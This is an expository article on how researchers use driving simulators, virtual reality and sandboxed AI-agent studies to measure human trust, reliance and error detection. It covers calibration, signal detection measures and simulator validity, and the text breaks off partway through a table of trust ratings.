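# Immersive simulation as a method for studying human trust in autonomous AI agents

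## What these studies try to find out

Researchers use immersive simulation to study how far people trust autonomous systems. They place a person in an artificial setting with such a system and record when the person relies on it, checks it and stops it. The setting may be a driving simulator, a virtual building inside a headset, or an ordinary computer screen on which an AI agent is at work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions in software with little step-by-step direction. Most of the research concerns aircraft, factories, cars and robots. Researchers began studying software agents more recently, and it is still unclear how much of the older work applies to them.

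In a simple example, an employee asks an agent to arrange a work trip. The agent compares flights, picks a hotel, reserves a car and shows a summary above an "approve" button. The summary is correct except that the flight lands on the evening of 3 March and the hotel booking starts on the 4th. The researcher included this error deliberately, as a planted failure, to see whether the employee notices it before pressing the button.

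Suppose a participant presses a button to approve an imaginary trip, and the AI agent that planned it got a date wrong. She may have believed that the agent does not make such mistakes. She may have doubted it but been in a hurry, or read every line and overlooked the date. Or she may not have cared, since the trip is imaginary. The button press looks the same in all of these cases, and much of the field's vocabulary exists to distinguish them.

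### Trust, reliance and oversight

Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve their goals when they stand to lose if it does not. This definition is close to the one in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that shaped most later work, except that Lee and See call trust an attitude. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, prefer "belief" because a belief can be used in calculations as a probability. A much-cited definition from research on organisations describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See object to defining trust as an intention or an act, since workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect what people do. A researcher who infers trust from behaviour alone will mistake these other influences for trust.

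Reliance is the behavior of accepting, following or not interfering with the system's action. Oversight is watching, checking, correcting or stopping the system. A person can do both within a minute, as when the employee checks the hotel dates against the flight, sees that they match and approves the booking.

People tend to rely on what they trust, but not always. In one of Wagner and colleagues' experiments, people who reported losing trust in a guide robot kept following it through a maze because they thought bad guidance was better than none. Employers and regulators can require operators to use a system they distrust, though Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, note that operators sometimes find creative ways to disable it. Lee and See point out that an operator may also trust the automation and still leave it off, because there is no time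 to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Some people never make a decision because they don't recognise that both an automated and a manual option exist, a failure that *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes of bad choices.

The relation between trust and oversight is even less straightforward. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while people with a weak tendency caught 18.7%. One would expect the opposite, with trusting people checking less and so missing more. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular system they are using. That explanation is a guess about one result, but the result is reason enough not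 to infer a person's vigilance from a trust questionnaire.

### When a situation calls for trust at all

A session with an autonomous system tests trust only under certain conditions. Wagner and colleagues derive four such conditions by modeling the encounter as a game between two players. The person first chooses whether to rely on the system, without knowing whether it will then perform or fail.

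Put numbers on the travel case. Checking the whole itinerary costs the employee ten minutes, whatever the agent has done. Approving it unread saves those ten minutes if the bookings are right, and costs her €200 for a last-minute room if they are wrong. The conditions are then:

1. If she relies, her outcome depends on whether the system performs, and the difference is large enough to matter to her.
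2. If she does not rely, her outcome is about the same whatever the system does.
3. Relying on a system that performs is better for her than not relying, and not relying is better than relying on a system that fails.
4. She believes it sufficiently likely that the system will perform.

In symbols, with $o$ for the value of an outcome to her, the third condition is

$$o(\text{rely, performs}) > o(\text{not rely}) > o(\text{rely, fails}).$$

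In short, she has a choice, and she loses only if she relies and the system fails.

A study can easily break one of these conditions by accident. If a wrong booking has no consequences for the participant, her outcome no longer depends on the agent, and her approval may show only that she wants to finish. If checking takes no effort, relying on the agent has no advantage over checking, and the ranking in the third condition no longer holds. To have a real choice, she must be able to inspect or refuse a booking and know that she can. Wagner and colleagues warn that an observer may mistake a decision for trust when the person felt there was no other option. The fourth condition excludes people who expect the system to fail and follow it anyway.

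These conditions define trust somewhat more narrowly than everyday speech does. Wagner and colleagues gave 128 people short stories about investing, hiring and finding a way out. When a story met the conditions, 93% of responses agreed that it involved trust, but when a story didn't meet them, only 66% agreed that it did not involve trust. So a participant may well report "trusting" an agent in a session that, by this definition, did not involve trust.

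### How much trust is right

Trust calibration is how closely trust or reliance matches what the system can do. Lee and See picture it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and means more trust or reliance than the system's reliability warrants. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", lies below it.

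Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor or decide badly. Disuse is neglect or underuse, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people left in charge of it. According to Lee and See, overtrust may lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse. Their examples of misuse are pilots who did not take control while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

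*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a paper on automated driving, treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as the mark of calibrated trust. This is convenient because behaviour is easier to observe than belief. But a driver can avoid misuse and disuse for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as a company rule.

A person's trust can also be right on average but wrong in the cases that matter. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An employee who feels equally comfortable with an agent that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time has poor resolution. They also add two kinds of specificity. If the employee's trust has functional specificity, she trusts the agent with flights but double-checks its reading of visa rules. If it has temporal specificity, she grows more careful on a day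 when the airline's website is returning errors.

*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) adopts a definition from Wagner's group in which a person overtrusts a system by underestimating the chance that it will err, the loss that would follow, or both. The employee may think the agent never gets dates wrong, or she may think the hotel will sort out any mistake. Telling her the agent's error rate would help only with the first belief. The paper distinguishes overtrust from complacency, which is a slackening of vigilance, because overtrust involves actively assuming that the system can do more than it can. Automation bias, a related term, is the tendency to give automated advice more authority than advice from other sources. Lewis and colleagues divide its effects into errors of omission, where the user fails to respond to a critical situation, and errors of commission,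 where the user follows the advice without looking at the other evidence.

A single missed error doesn't prove overtrust. If the agent gets one trip in 500 wrong and a wrong trip costs €200, approving a trip unread costs 40 cents on average, much less than paying an employee to spend ten minutes checking it. A participant who approves everything unread is then behaving sensibly, even though she will miss the planted failure every time. Before calling this overtrust, a researcher needs to know how reliable the agent is, what the participant had reason to think about it, and whether her behaviour changes when its reliability does.

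### Why researchers simulate

Researchers don't wait for real errors because they are too rare. At that error rate, a researcher would have to follow about 20,000 trips to see forty people each encounter one, and the errors would differ in type, severity and how easy they were to spot. In a car or a burning building, an error could also kill someone. *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance* (Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues, 2016) lists the advantages of a simulator: full control of the scenario, safe access to dangerous situations, as many identical repetitions as the researcher wants, abundant data and lower cost. However, participants know that they are in a study, and three kinds of platform deal with this in different ways.

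A driving simulator seats the participant at the controls of a car in front of a projected road. In a fixed-base simulator, the car stays still. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2016) used one in Beijing for *Evaluation of the effects of school zone signs and markings on speed*. It is a real car facing three large screens, and it records braking and accelerating thirty times a second. A moving-base simulator adds motion. In the one Klüver and colleagues describe at the carmaker Daimler, a full car body stands inside a dome that six actuators tilt and shift, and a sled carries the whole assembly along a 12.5-metre rail. For research on trust, the crucial moment is often the take-over request, when an automated car signals that the driver must resume control.

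A virtual reality headset replaces the wearer's surroundings with a simulated scene, which it redraws as the wearer's head moves. It suits studies of how people physically act in places too dangerous to build, such as a burning building where a robot points towards an exit. Wagner and colleagues have studied robot-guided evacuation for years. Some of their experiments used a cheaper setup, in which participants saw a first-person view on their own screens and walked using the arrow keys.

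In a sandboxed agent study, the participant directs or watches an AI agent in a contained environment where its actions do limited harm. The environment might hold a copy of a booking site, a mailbox full of invented messages and a payment card with no money behind it. Lewis and colleagues distinguish automation, which carries out the actions its designers programmed, from autonomous systems, which can respond to situations their designers did not anticipate. AI agents are autonomous in this sense, which complicates the experiment because a live agent may make errors that nobody planted, or avoid the situation in which a planted error would have appeared. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* treats calibration as a central human-factors problem now that agents are starting to play a part in decisions that people make under time pressure.

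### Immersion and presence

Immersion is how fully the equipment surrounds the senses and responds to movement. Presence is the participant's feeling of being in the simulated place. Greater immersion does not reliably make behaviour more realistic. Klüver and colleagues cite experiments on sideways motion in driving simulators in which reproducing 60 to 70% of the real movement worked better than reproducing all of it.

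In *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, Slater (2009) divides presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the sense of being in the place that the equipment depicts, and plausibility is the sense that the events there are really happening. Slater argues that when people experience both, they respond realistically to virtual events, such as a fire, even though they know that they are not there and that the events are not real.

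Slater and colleagues attribute the two illusions to different sources in a 2022 update, *A Separate Reality*. Place illusion depends on perceiving with the body much as in ordinary life: turning the head changes the view, and bending down shows what is under the table. The illusion breaks when someone looks closely at an object and sees pixels. Plausibility depends on whether the surroundings respond to the participant, whether events refer to them personally, and whether a familiar kind of situation unfolds as they expect. The last requirement is hard to meet because expectations vary with what each person knows. Some participants rejected a virtual bar fight over football because no football fan would drink in a bar with that décor. Doctors seeing virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer on their virtual desk. Yet people looking down into a virtual atrium accepted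 without comment a whale swimming between the buildings.

Participants may also respond to things the researcher did not intend. In a pilot study using a virtual reconstruction of a 1983 rock concert, about half of the twenty participants perceived unpleasant events that nobody had programmed, such as audience members staring at them. It is worth asking participants afterwards what they thought was happening.

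Slater's distinction between place illusion and plausibility comes from virtual reality, but it also helps with sandboxed agent studies. An employee who supervises a booking agent already works at a desk in front of a screen, so the simulation needs to create little place illusion. It still has to be plausible. If the hotels have silly names, or the traveller has no reason to go to Lisbon, it makes sense for the employee not to bother about the dates.

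### What it means for a simulation to be valid

Ecological validity, in the common modern sense, is how far behaviour in a study represents behaviour in the setting the study is meant to describe. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, think this concept does more harm than good. They say that researchers seldom explain what they mean by it and that critics use it to attack almost any experiment. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something much more exact, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the thing in the world that the cue indicates. In his sense, the ecological validity of a green tick beside a hotel booking would be how well the tick predicts that the booking is right. Later writers confused this with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design, in which researchers sample situations as carefully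 as they sample people.

Holleman and colleagues want researchers to name the particular context they care about instead of appealing to "the real world". This is good advice for anyone judging a study of agents. "People who use AI agents" is too vague to generalise to, but one can compare an experiment with a specific setting, such as "office staff who approve twenty trips a week with company money, three months after getting the agent".

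Where researchers can also observe the real setting, they can compare it with the simulation numerically. A simulator has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the real setting. It has relative validity if it gives the same ordering or direction of effects, even if the values differ. For example, if drivers went 10 km/h faster in a simulator than in reality on every type of road, the speeds would be wrong but the comparison between road types would still be right. For relative validity, some researchers, including Klüver and colleagues, also require the differences between conditions to be the same size as in the real setting.

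In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) gave 24 drivers a placebo and two doses of dronabinol, an oral form of the main active compound in cannabis. They tested each driver on a real road and in a fixed-base simulator, measuring weaving (how much the car's position in its lane varies) and how long drivers took to match the speed changes of a car in front.

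| Average | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving, road (cm) | 19.58 | 20.99 | 22.05 |
| Weaving, simulator (cm) | 20.27 | 21.13 | 23.27 |
| Delay, road (s) | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Delay, simulator (s) | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

The simulator measured weaving well. Its values were within about a centimetre of those from the road, which Veldstra and colleagues took as support for absolute validity, and weaving increased with dose in both settings. But the effect of the smaller dose was statistically significant only on the road, so researchers using the simulator alone might have concluded that this dose was harmless. The results for delay were misleading. Drivers reacted faster in the simulator at every dose, and the longest delay came from the smaller dose on the road but from the larger dose in the simulator. Since the same drivers in the same simulator gave usable results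 on only one of the two measures, it makes little sense to call a simulator valid without specifying the measure.

The kind of validity a study needs depends on its question. Klüver and colleagues consider relative validity sufficient for most driving experiments, because these compare conditions, but they require absolute validity for figures such as the time a driver needs after a take-over request. For the travel agent, relative validity is also enough to test whether people catch more errors with a warning beside unusual bookings than without one. A company that wants to know what share of wrong bookings its staff will let through needs absolute validity.

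## Measuring trust, reliance and the detection of errors

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, what they do and how their bodies react. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures in use across these three families. The most common was a scale that researchers had made up themselves, often a single question. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview of the driving research, argues that many measures lack objectivity, reliability or validity. Two experimenters may score the same behaviour differently, repeated measurements may disagree even when trust has not changed, or the measure may capture something other than trust.

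### Questionnaires and ratings

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. It has twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system", which participants rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury regarded trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, so many researchers reverse the five distrust scores and average all twelve.

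In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested the practice of measuring trust and distrust as a single score. Their 1,485 participants each watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The machine worked properly in one video and failed in the other, where either the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot said the sky was brown. A single factor did not fit the participants' answers well. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better, though still imperfectly. The two scores correlated at −0.70, so each accounts for only about half the variation in the other. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

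*Trust in automated vehicles* offers a more mundane explanation: people respond differently to negatively worded statements on any subject, which can by itself produce a second factor. Positive mood correlated much more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17), which suggests two distinct attitudes, but a wording effect could produce the same pattern. Reporting both scores takes no extra work and avoids assuming either explanation. A larger concern is that these participants watched other people's encounters and had nothing at stake, so it is uncertain whether their answers have the same structure as those of someone supervising an agent entrusted with company money.

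Researchers also reword the statements to suit their system. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, and they themselves changed "the system" to "the AI". The term used for a technology affects how people judge it, but few researchers check whether the altered scale still works.

A single rating, such as "How much do you trust the agent right now, from 0 to 10?", takes a few seconds, so the researcher can repeat it after every task and follow changes that a long form at the end would obscure. But nobody knows exactly what the participant was rating. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022) asked 30 drivers on Dutch roads for spoken ratings every 40 seconds, with separate questions about the automation and the situation as a whole. With the automation on, trust in the situation averaged 83.7%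 and trust in the automation 75.4%. Stapel and colleagues presume the difference reflects the drivers' confidence in themselves. An employee who rates her trust in a booking agent may likewise be thinking of her own ability to fix whatever goes wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* accepts single questions only where there is no alternative.

Asking more often creates other problems. The same 30 drivers also had a pressure sensor on one thumb and were asked to squeeze it whenever they felt at risk. Half of them sometimes forgot, half sometimes pressed late, six found the task distracting, and only eight reported no difficulty. The device had worked well in a driving simulator, so a measure that works in a simulator may not work on the road. Interrupting someone at a desk is less dangerous, but a question about trust just before a planted failure may lead participants to expect that something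 will go wrong, so it is safer to ask afterwards.

### Choices to rely or intervene

Software can record every approval, correction and interruption without disturbing anyone. These records show reliance and intervention, which are often what the researcher cares about. But *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that they don't show whether someone trusts the system or relies on it without trusting it, as the people in the maze did.

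People can also agree with a system without relying on it. If the employee would have picked the same flight herself, her approval is not evidence that the agent influenced her. Researchers can address this by also collecting people's own answers. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The overall agreement rate would have hidden this reluctance, since people and AI gave the same answer in most cases. But this method suits advice better than agents. Someone who has already committed to an answer may defend it, and a person who delegates a trip usually has no itinerary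 of her own to compare.

Drivers' posture can also indicate how much they trust automation. Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, put 25 drivers in a simulated car that steered and braked by itself. One group received instructions for Level 2 automation, which the driver must supervise constantly, and the other for Level 3, in which the driver need only take over on request. Each driver experienced eight near-misses with a car that an experimenter drove from a linked simulator. The researchers scored hand position from video, from 1 (both hands off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top), and took higher scores as a sign of lower trust. The Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45, but neither of two trust questionnaires, one of them Jian's, showed a significant difference between the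 groups. Petkac and colleagues conclude that questionnaires may miss aspects of trust that behaviour reveals.

The study supports this only weakly. The car behaved identically for both groups, and the Level 2 drivers had instructions to keep their hands on the wheel, so their higher hands may show only that they followed instructions. Petkac and colleagues mention compliance as a limitation, but they connect it with the Level 3 group's instruction to be ready to take over. With so few drivers, the questionnaires could easily have missed a real difference. Within the Level 3 group, drivers who reported less distrust also held their hands higher, although higher hands on the hand scale are meant to indicate more distrust.

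Stapel and colleagues found that drivers who trusted the automation more tended to keep their feet away from the pedals for longer, but foot position did not change as a driver's trust rose or fell during the trip. Posture may therefore distinguish more trusting people from less trusting ones without being useful for tracking one person's trust from minute to minute.

### Gaze, checking and response time

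Eye tracking shows where a person looks and how often they monitor the system. In automated driving, people who report more trust tend to look at the road less often. However, ten of the 30 drivers in the Delft study could not wear the eye-tracking glasses because they needed their own glasses to drive. In a sandboxed agent study, the researcher can get similar information by logging which confirmations and web pages the participant opens.

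These records show whether someone checked, but a person can look at an error without noticing it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, requires that the relevant cue be accessible in time and, separately, that the person be able to notice it and distinguish it from other cues. If the agent's summary leaves out the hotel's check-in date, even careful reading won't reveal the mistake, and the researcher should attribute the missed error to the display.

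Response time is just as easy to record but harder to interpret, because a quick approval may reflect trust, haste, indifference or an easy case. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Participants who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while those who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation took 48.5 seconds and were not significantly more accurate. They presumably spent some of the extra time operating the tools. Response time is most informative when it is very short. An employee who approves a 300-word itinerary four seconds after it appears has not read it, but a delay of a minute doesn't show whether the employee was reading or doing something else, such as answering an email.

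### Bodily signals

Arousal affects the heart, the pupils and the skin's electrical conductance, which changes with sweat. These signals are useful because researchers can record them continuously without questioning the participant, though this requires electrodes and an eye tracker. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that lower skin conductance is associated with greater trust in automation.

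Stapel and colleagues tested how well such signals indicate perceived risk outside the laboratory. They recorded drivers' skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size in a Toyota Corolla with adaptive cruise control and steering support, and compared moments of risk with uneventful driving. Averaged over many events, skin conductance rose when drivers reported risk, braked hard or came close to a collision, but the rise was distinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in fewer than half of the individual events. Heart rate rose only with hard braking, and pupils widened only with hard braking or when the car corrected a drift out of the lane. A neural network given ten seconds of all three signals correctly classified 58.6% of the risky events and 63.7% of the uneventful moments, where guessing would get half of each. Drivers sometimes reported risk late or forgot to report it, which may explain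 part of the network's poor performance because it was trained partly on those reports. Stapel and colleagues think the most likely explanation, however, is that the signals are not specific enough to perceived risk.

A simulator can repeat the same event for every participant, which makes an average physiological response easier to detect. But arousal and distrust can still occur separately. A driver's heart may race because the automation worries her or because another car cut in, and an employee with no money at stake may feel nothing whether or not she trusts the agent.

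### The calibration gap and resolution

None of these measures shows by itself whether a person relies too much. For that, the researcher has to compare reliance with what the system deserves. The simplest comparison is the calibration gap,

$$G = R - S,$$

where $R$ is the share of outputs on which the person relies and $S$ is the share that the system gets right. If an employee approves 95% of an agent's bookings unchanged and 80% are correct, the gap is +15 percentage points, which points towards overtrust. A negative gap points towards undertrust.

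The gap is an average, so it can conceal errors that cancel out. Suppose that the agent is right about 95% of flights and 65% of visa rules, and the employee relies on it for 80% of each. Her gap is −15 points for flights and +15 for visas, and zero if she handles equal numbers of both. What she lacks is resolution, which one can calculate by comparing two levels of reliability:

$$\text{resolution} = \frac{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}{S_{\text{high}} - S_{\text{low}}}.$$

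A value of 1 means that reliance changes as much as reliability does, and 0 means that reliance does not change. Her value is (80 − 80)/(95 − 65) = 0. To measure resolution, a study must vary the system's reliability and give participants some way to learn that it has changed.

A zero gap is not always ideal. With an agent that gets only one trip in 500 wrong, approving everything unread is sensible, yet it leaves a small positive gap.

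*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a testbed that recalculates, at every step of a conversation, the gap between a person's trust in a chatbot and the chatbot's trustworthiness. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, over 144 steps in all. The testbed estimates trust on a scale from 0 to 1, giving about 85% of the weight to whether the person accepted the last answer and the rest to their ratings. It estimates trustworthiness on the same scale, starting from 0.925, the language model's score on a general knowledge test. A hidden observer then records good and bad events, which raise or lower that estimate. A gap above a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08, depending on the task, counts as over-trust or under-trust.

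Much of what the testbed recorded follows from its settings. Every session opened in "under-trust" because participants' initial trust, measured by questionnaire, was between 0.54 and 0.75, while the machine estimate always began at 0.925. When the observer introduced a flaw, the machine estimate dropped before the participant had rated the flawed answer, so the log could show over-trust even for someone who spotted the flaw at once. In one session the largest gap, +0.384, arose this way, and the participant's trust fell at the next step.

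Even allowing for the delay, the estimate of human trust did not change after 16 of 25 such flaws. The participants may have missed these flaws or noticed them and thought them unimportant, and researchers cannot tell which from the log. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the two scales to be comparable, and they present the results as a description of the testbed, not its users. The simple difference between the reliance rate and the success rate is a cruder measure, but the two rates are comparable because both are shares of the same set of outputs, and a researcher who planted the failures knows the success rate.

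### Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

A person can have a calibration gap of zero and still miss every error. If an agent gives 40 outputs, 8 of them faulty, and a participant flags 8 sound outputs and accepts the rest, her reliance rate and the agent's accuracy are both 80%, although she accepted all 8 faulty outputs.

Signal detection theory deals with this by separating two things: how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones, and how readily the person objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The calculation starts from the hit rate $H$, which is the share of faulty outputs that the person flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of sound outputs that the person flags. Sensitivity $d'$ and the criterion $c$ are then

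$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

The function $z$ converts a rate into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A $d'$ of 0 means the person flags correct outputs as often as faulty ones. A positive $c$ means the person needs a lot of evidence before objecting, and a negative $c$ means they need little.

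Two people review the same 40 outputs:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged (of 8) | 4 | 6 |
| Sound outputs flagged (of 32) | 2 | 12 |
| Hit rate | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| Reliance rate | 85% | 55% |
| Calibration gap | +5 points | −25 points |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 1.53 | 0.99 |
| Criterion $c$ | 0.77 | −0.18 |

For A, $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.0625) = -1.53$, which gives $d' = 0 + 1.53$ and $c = 1.53/2$. Judging by the flags, B trusts the agent less than A does. B also catches more faults, but only because B flags nearly half of all outputs, and B is worse at telling good outputs from bad. If A kept the same sensitivity but flagged outputs as readily as B, then under the model A would catch six or seven of the faults and flag about nine sound outputs, which is more faults caught and fewer sound outputs flagged than B.

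B may still be the better supervisor, even though A has higher sensitivity. Suppose the outputs are travel bookings, each flag leads to a ten-minute check that settles whether there is a fault, and each missed fault costs €200. B raises twelve more flags than A, which take two hours to check, and catches two more faults, which saves €400. B's approach is then cheaper unless the employee's time costs more than €200 an hour. The company would do best to get A to flag more bookings.

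With only eight faults, the standard error of each $d'$ is a little over 0.5, about as large as the difference between A and B, so that difference could easily be chance. The difference in $c$ is more than twice its standard error, so it is less likely to be chance. When there are very few faults, a participant may also catch all or none of them, and $z$ is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces 0 with $0.5/n$ and 1 with $(n - 0.5)/n$, where $n$ is the number of cases. With a single planted failure, both formulas give 0.5, so a person who caught it gets the same hit rate as a person who missed it. A study with one failure per participant can therefore report the share of people who caught it, but cannot measure any individual's sensitivity.

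Measuring sensitivity ($d'$) separately from the criterion ($c$) revealed an effect of AI advice in Benk and Miller's experiment that accuracy did not show. People judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, with AI suggestions that were right 70% of the time. The suggestions had no significant effect on accuracy or $d'$, but they lowered $c$ by about 0.2, and by 0.34 when they came with an explanation, meaning that people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Knowledge of the subject improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, which is debatable because people without AI help were very reluctant to say yes ($c$ of about 1.16) and the suggestions moved them closer to neutral. Whether the shift is harmful depends on whether it is worse to miss a theme or to report one that isn't there.

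Studies differ in what they count as a hit, which changes the meaning of $c$. Benk and Miller count finding a theme, while Berger and colleagues count following correct advice. A positive $c$ in Berger and colleagues' analysis therefore describes someone who resists the AI, whereas in the example above it describes someone who lets the AI's outputs through. Berger and colleagues report that participants followed correct advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time on average, which corresponds to a $d'$ of only about 0.4.

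### Which measure answers which question

A company can use the hit rate to estimate how many bad bookings its staff will let through, and the false-alarm rate to estimate how many good ones they will wrongly flag. It doesn't need a trust questionnaire for this. To explain why staff let bad bookings through, a researcher needs the questionnaire and a record of what each person opened before approving.

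| Question | Measure | What the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do people believe the agent will serve them? | Questionnaire, with trust and distrust scored separately | Original wording, and a real stake for the participant |
| When does that belief change? | Short repeated rating | Pauses between tasks, and no question just before a failure |
| Do people rely on the agent more than it deserves? | Calibration gap | A known success rate |
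| Do people adjust when the agent gets better or worse? | Resolution | At least two levels of reliability |
| Did people check? | Gaze, or a log of pages opened | A display on which the error is visible |
| Can people tell faulty outputs from sound ones? | $d'$ | Many outputs, with more than a handful of faults |
| How readily do people object? | $c$ | The same outputs, and the cost of each kind of mistake |
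| Does a type of event alarm people on average? | Skin conductance | Many repetitions of the same event |

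## Driving simulators

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes from minute to minute comes from driving simulators. In most studies, the participant practises, hands control to the automation and turns to another task, such as a game. She then either hears a take-over request or has to notice without help that the car is making a mistake.

### How a session runs

Researchers must choose between a fixed-base and a moving-base simulator. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025), a study from Pohang, South Korea, used a 40-inch monitor with a gaming steering wheel and pedals. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues used a University of Iowa simulator that moves a dome containing a whole car over an area of 400 square metres. They note that experiments on adaptive cruise control in the 1990s gave similar results with and without motion, but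 they think motion matters at higher levels of automation, because a driver looking at a tablet learns what the car is doing mainly by feel. A fixed-base simulator doesn't provide this feedback, so a silent failure may be harder to notice there than on a road. Few research groups have access to a machine like the one in Iowa.

Simulators can also make people ill, especially when they see the car moving but do not feel it. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lost one of 25 participants to nausea in one of its two Munich experiments. Researchers can screen out people prone to motion sickness, but their results then apply only to people who are not prone to it. Participants who feel slightly sick but carry on are a worse problem, because they may look up from a tablet to settle their stomachs, and an eye tracker will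 record this as checking the road.

A practice drive gets participants used to the controls, so that researchers do not mistake clumsy steering for surprise. It lasted two minutes in Munich, five in Pohang and seven in Iowa. In Pohang and Iowa it included take-over requests, so participants already knew the alarm when their reaction times were measured. Drivers who hear it for the first time in their own cars may well take longer to react.

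Instructions also affect what a simulator study measures. The Pohang drivers were told to take over as quickly as possible, so their speed reflects ability more than habit. Nkusi and colleagues wanted more natural behaviour, so they asked people to imagine driving home after a busy day and to make the journey as comfortable as they could.

The second task gives people something to look at besides the road, and the time they spend on it serves as a measure of reliance. Kraus and colleagues, at Ulm University, used Tetris in one experiment and switched to Angry Birds in the next because players can interrupt it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, let drivers watch YouTube and saw that having to pause the video by hand complicated the drivers' response to a fault. Prizes also make this measure harder to interpret. Schwarz and colleagues offered $15 for a high score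 in a trivia quiz, so a driver may have kept her eyes on the quiz because she trusted the car or because she wanted the money.

If the car issues a take-over request, the researcher decides how much time the driver gets. Schwarz and colleagues cite an experiment that gave drivers either five or seven seconds before an obstacle. Drivers could take over within a couple of seconds in both cases, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. In a silent malfunction, the display still shows the automation as active while the car fails to respond. This tests whether the driver is watching, but gives the researcher no obvious moment to start timing. Nkusi and colleagues started timing when the car passed a 10 km/h sign without slowing, because the failure began there.

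Throughout the drive, the computer records steering and pedal movements, 60 times a second in Pohang and 240 times a second in Iowa. Trust ratings take more planning because asking for them can interrupt the drive. Kraus and colleagues paused the simulation after every overtaking manoeuvre for a short questionnaire. Ebinger and colleagues avoided pausing by asking a single spoken question over an intercom while the car kept driving.

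### How trust rises, falls and recovers

In their first experiment, Kraus and colleagues put 31 people with an average age of 24 in a mock-up car facing a 200-degree projection of a motorway. The car could overtake by itself but sometimes had to hand back control. Participants played Tetris while it drove, and would lose their score if they had an accident or broke a traffic rule. They rated their trust after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres, using a shortened version of Jian's questionnaire. Just before the fourth rating, the car malfunctioned for 16 participants, sounding a signal, slowing down and stopping at the side of the road.

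A second experiment, with 47 people, had no take-over requests, and about half of the participants received an explanation of malfunctions beforehand. The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7. For the group without a malfunction, the columns refer to the same points in the drive.

| Group | Start | Before malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no malfunction | 4.88 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
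| First experiment, malfunction | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, no explanation | 4.95 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, explanation | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

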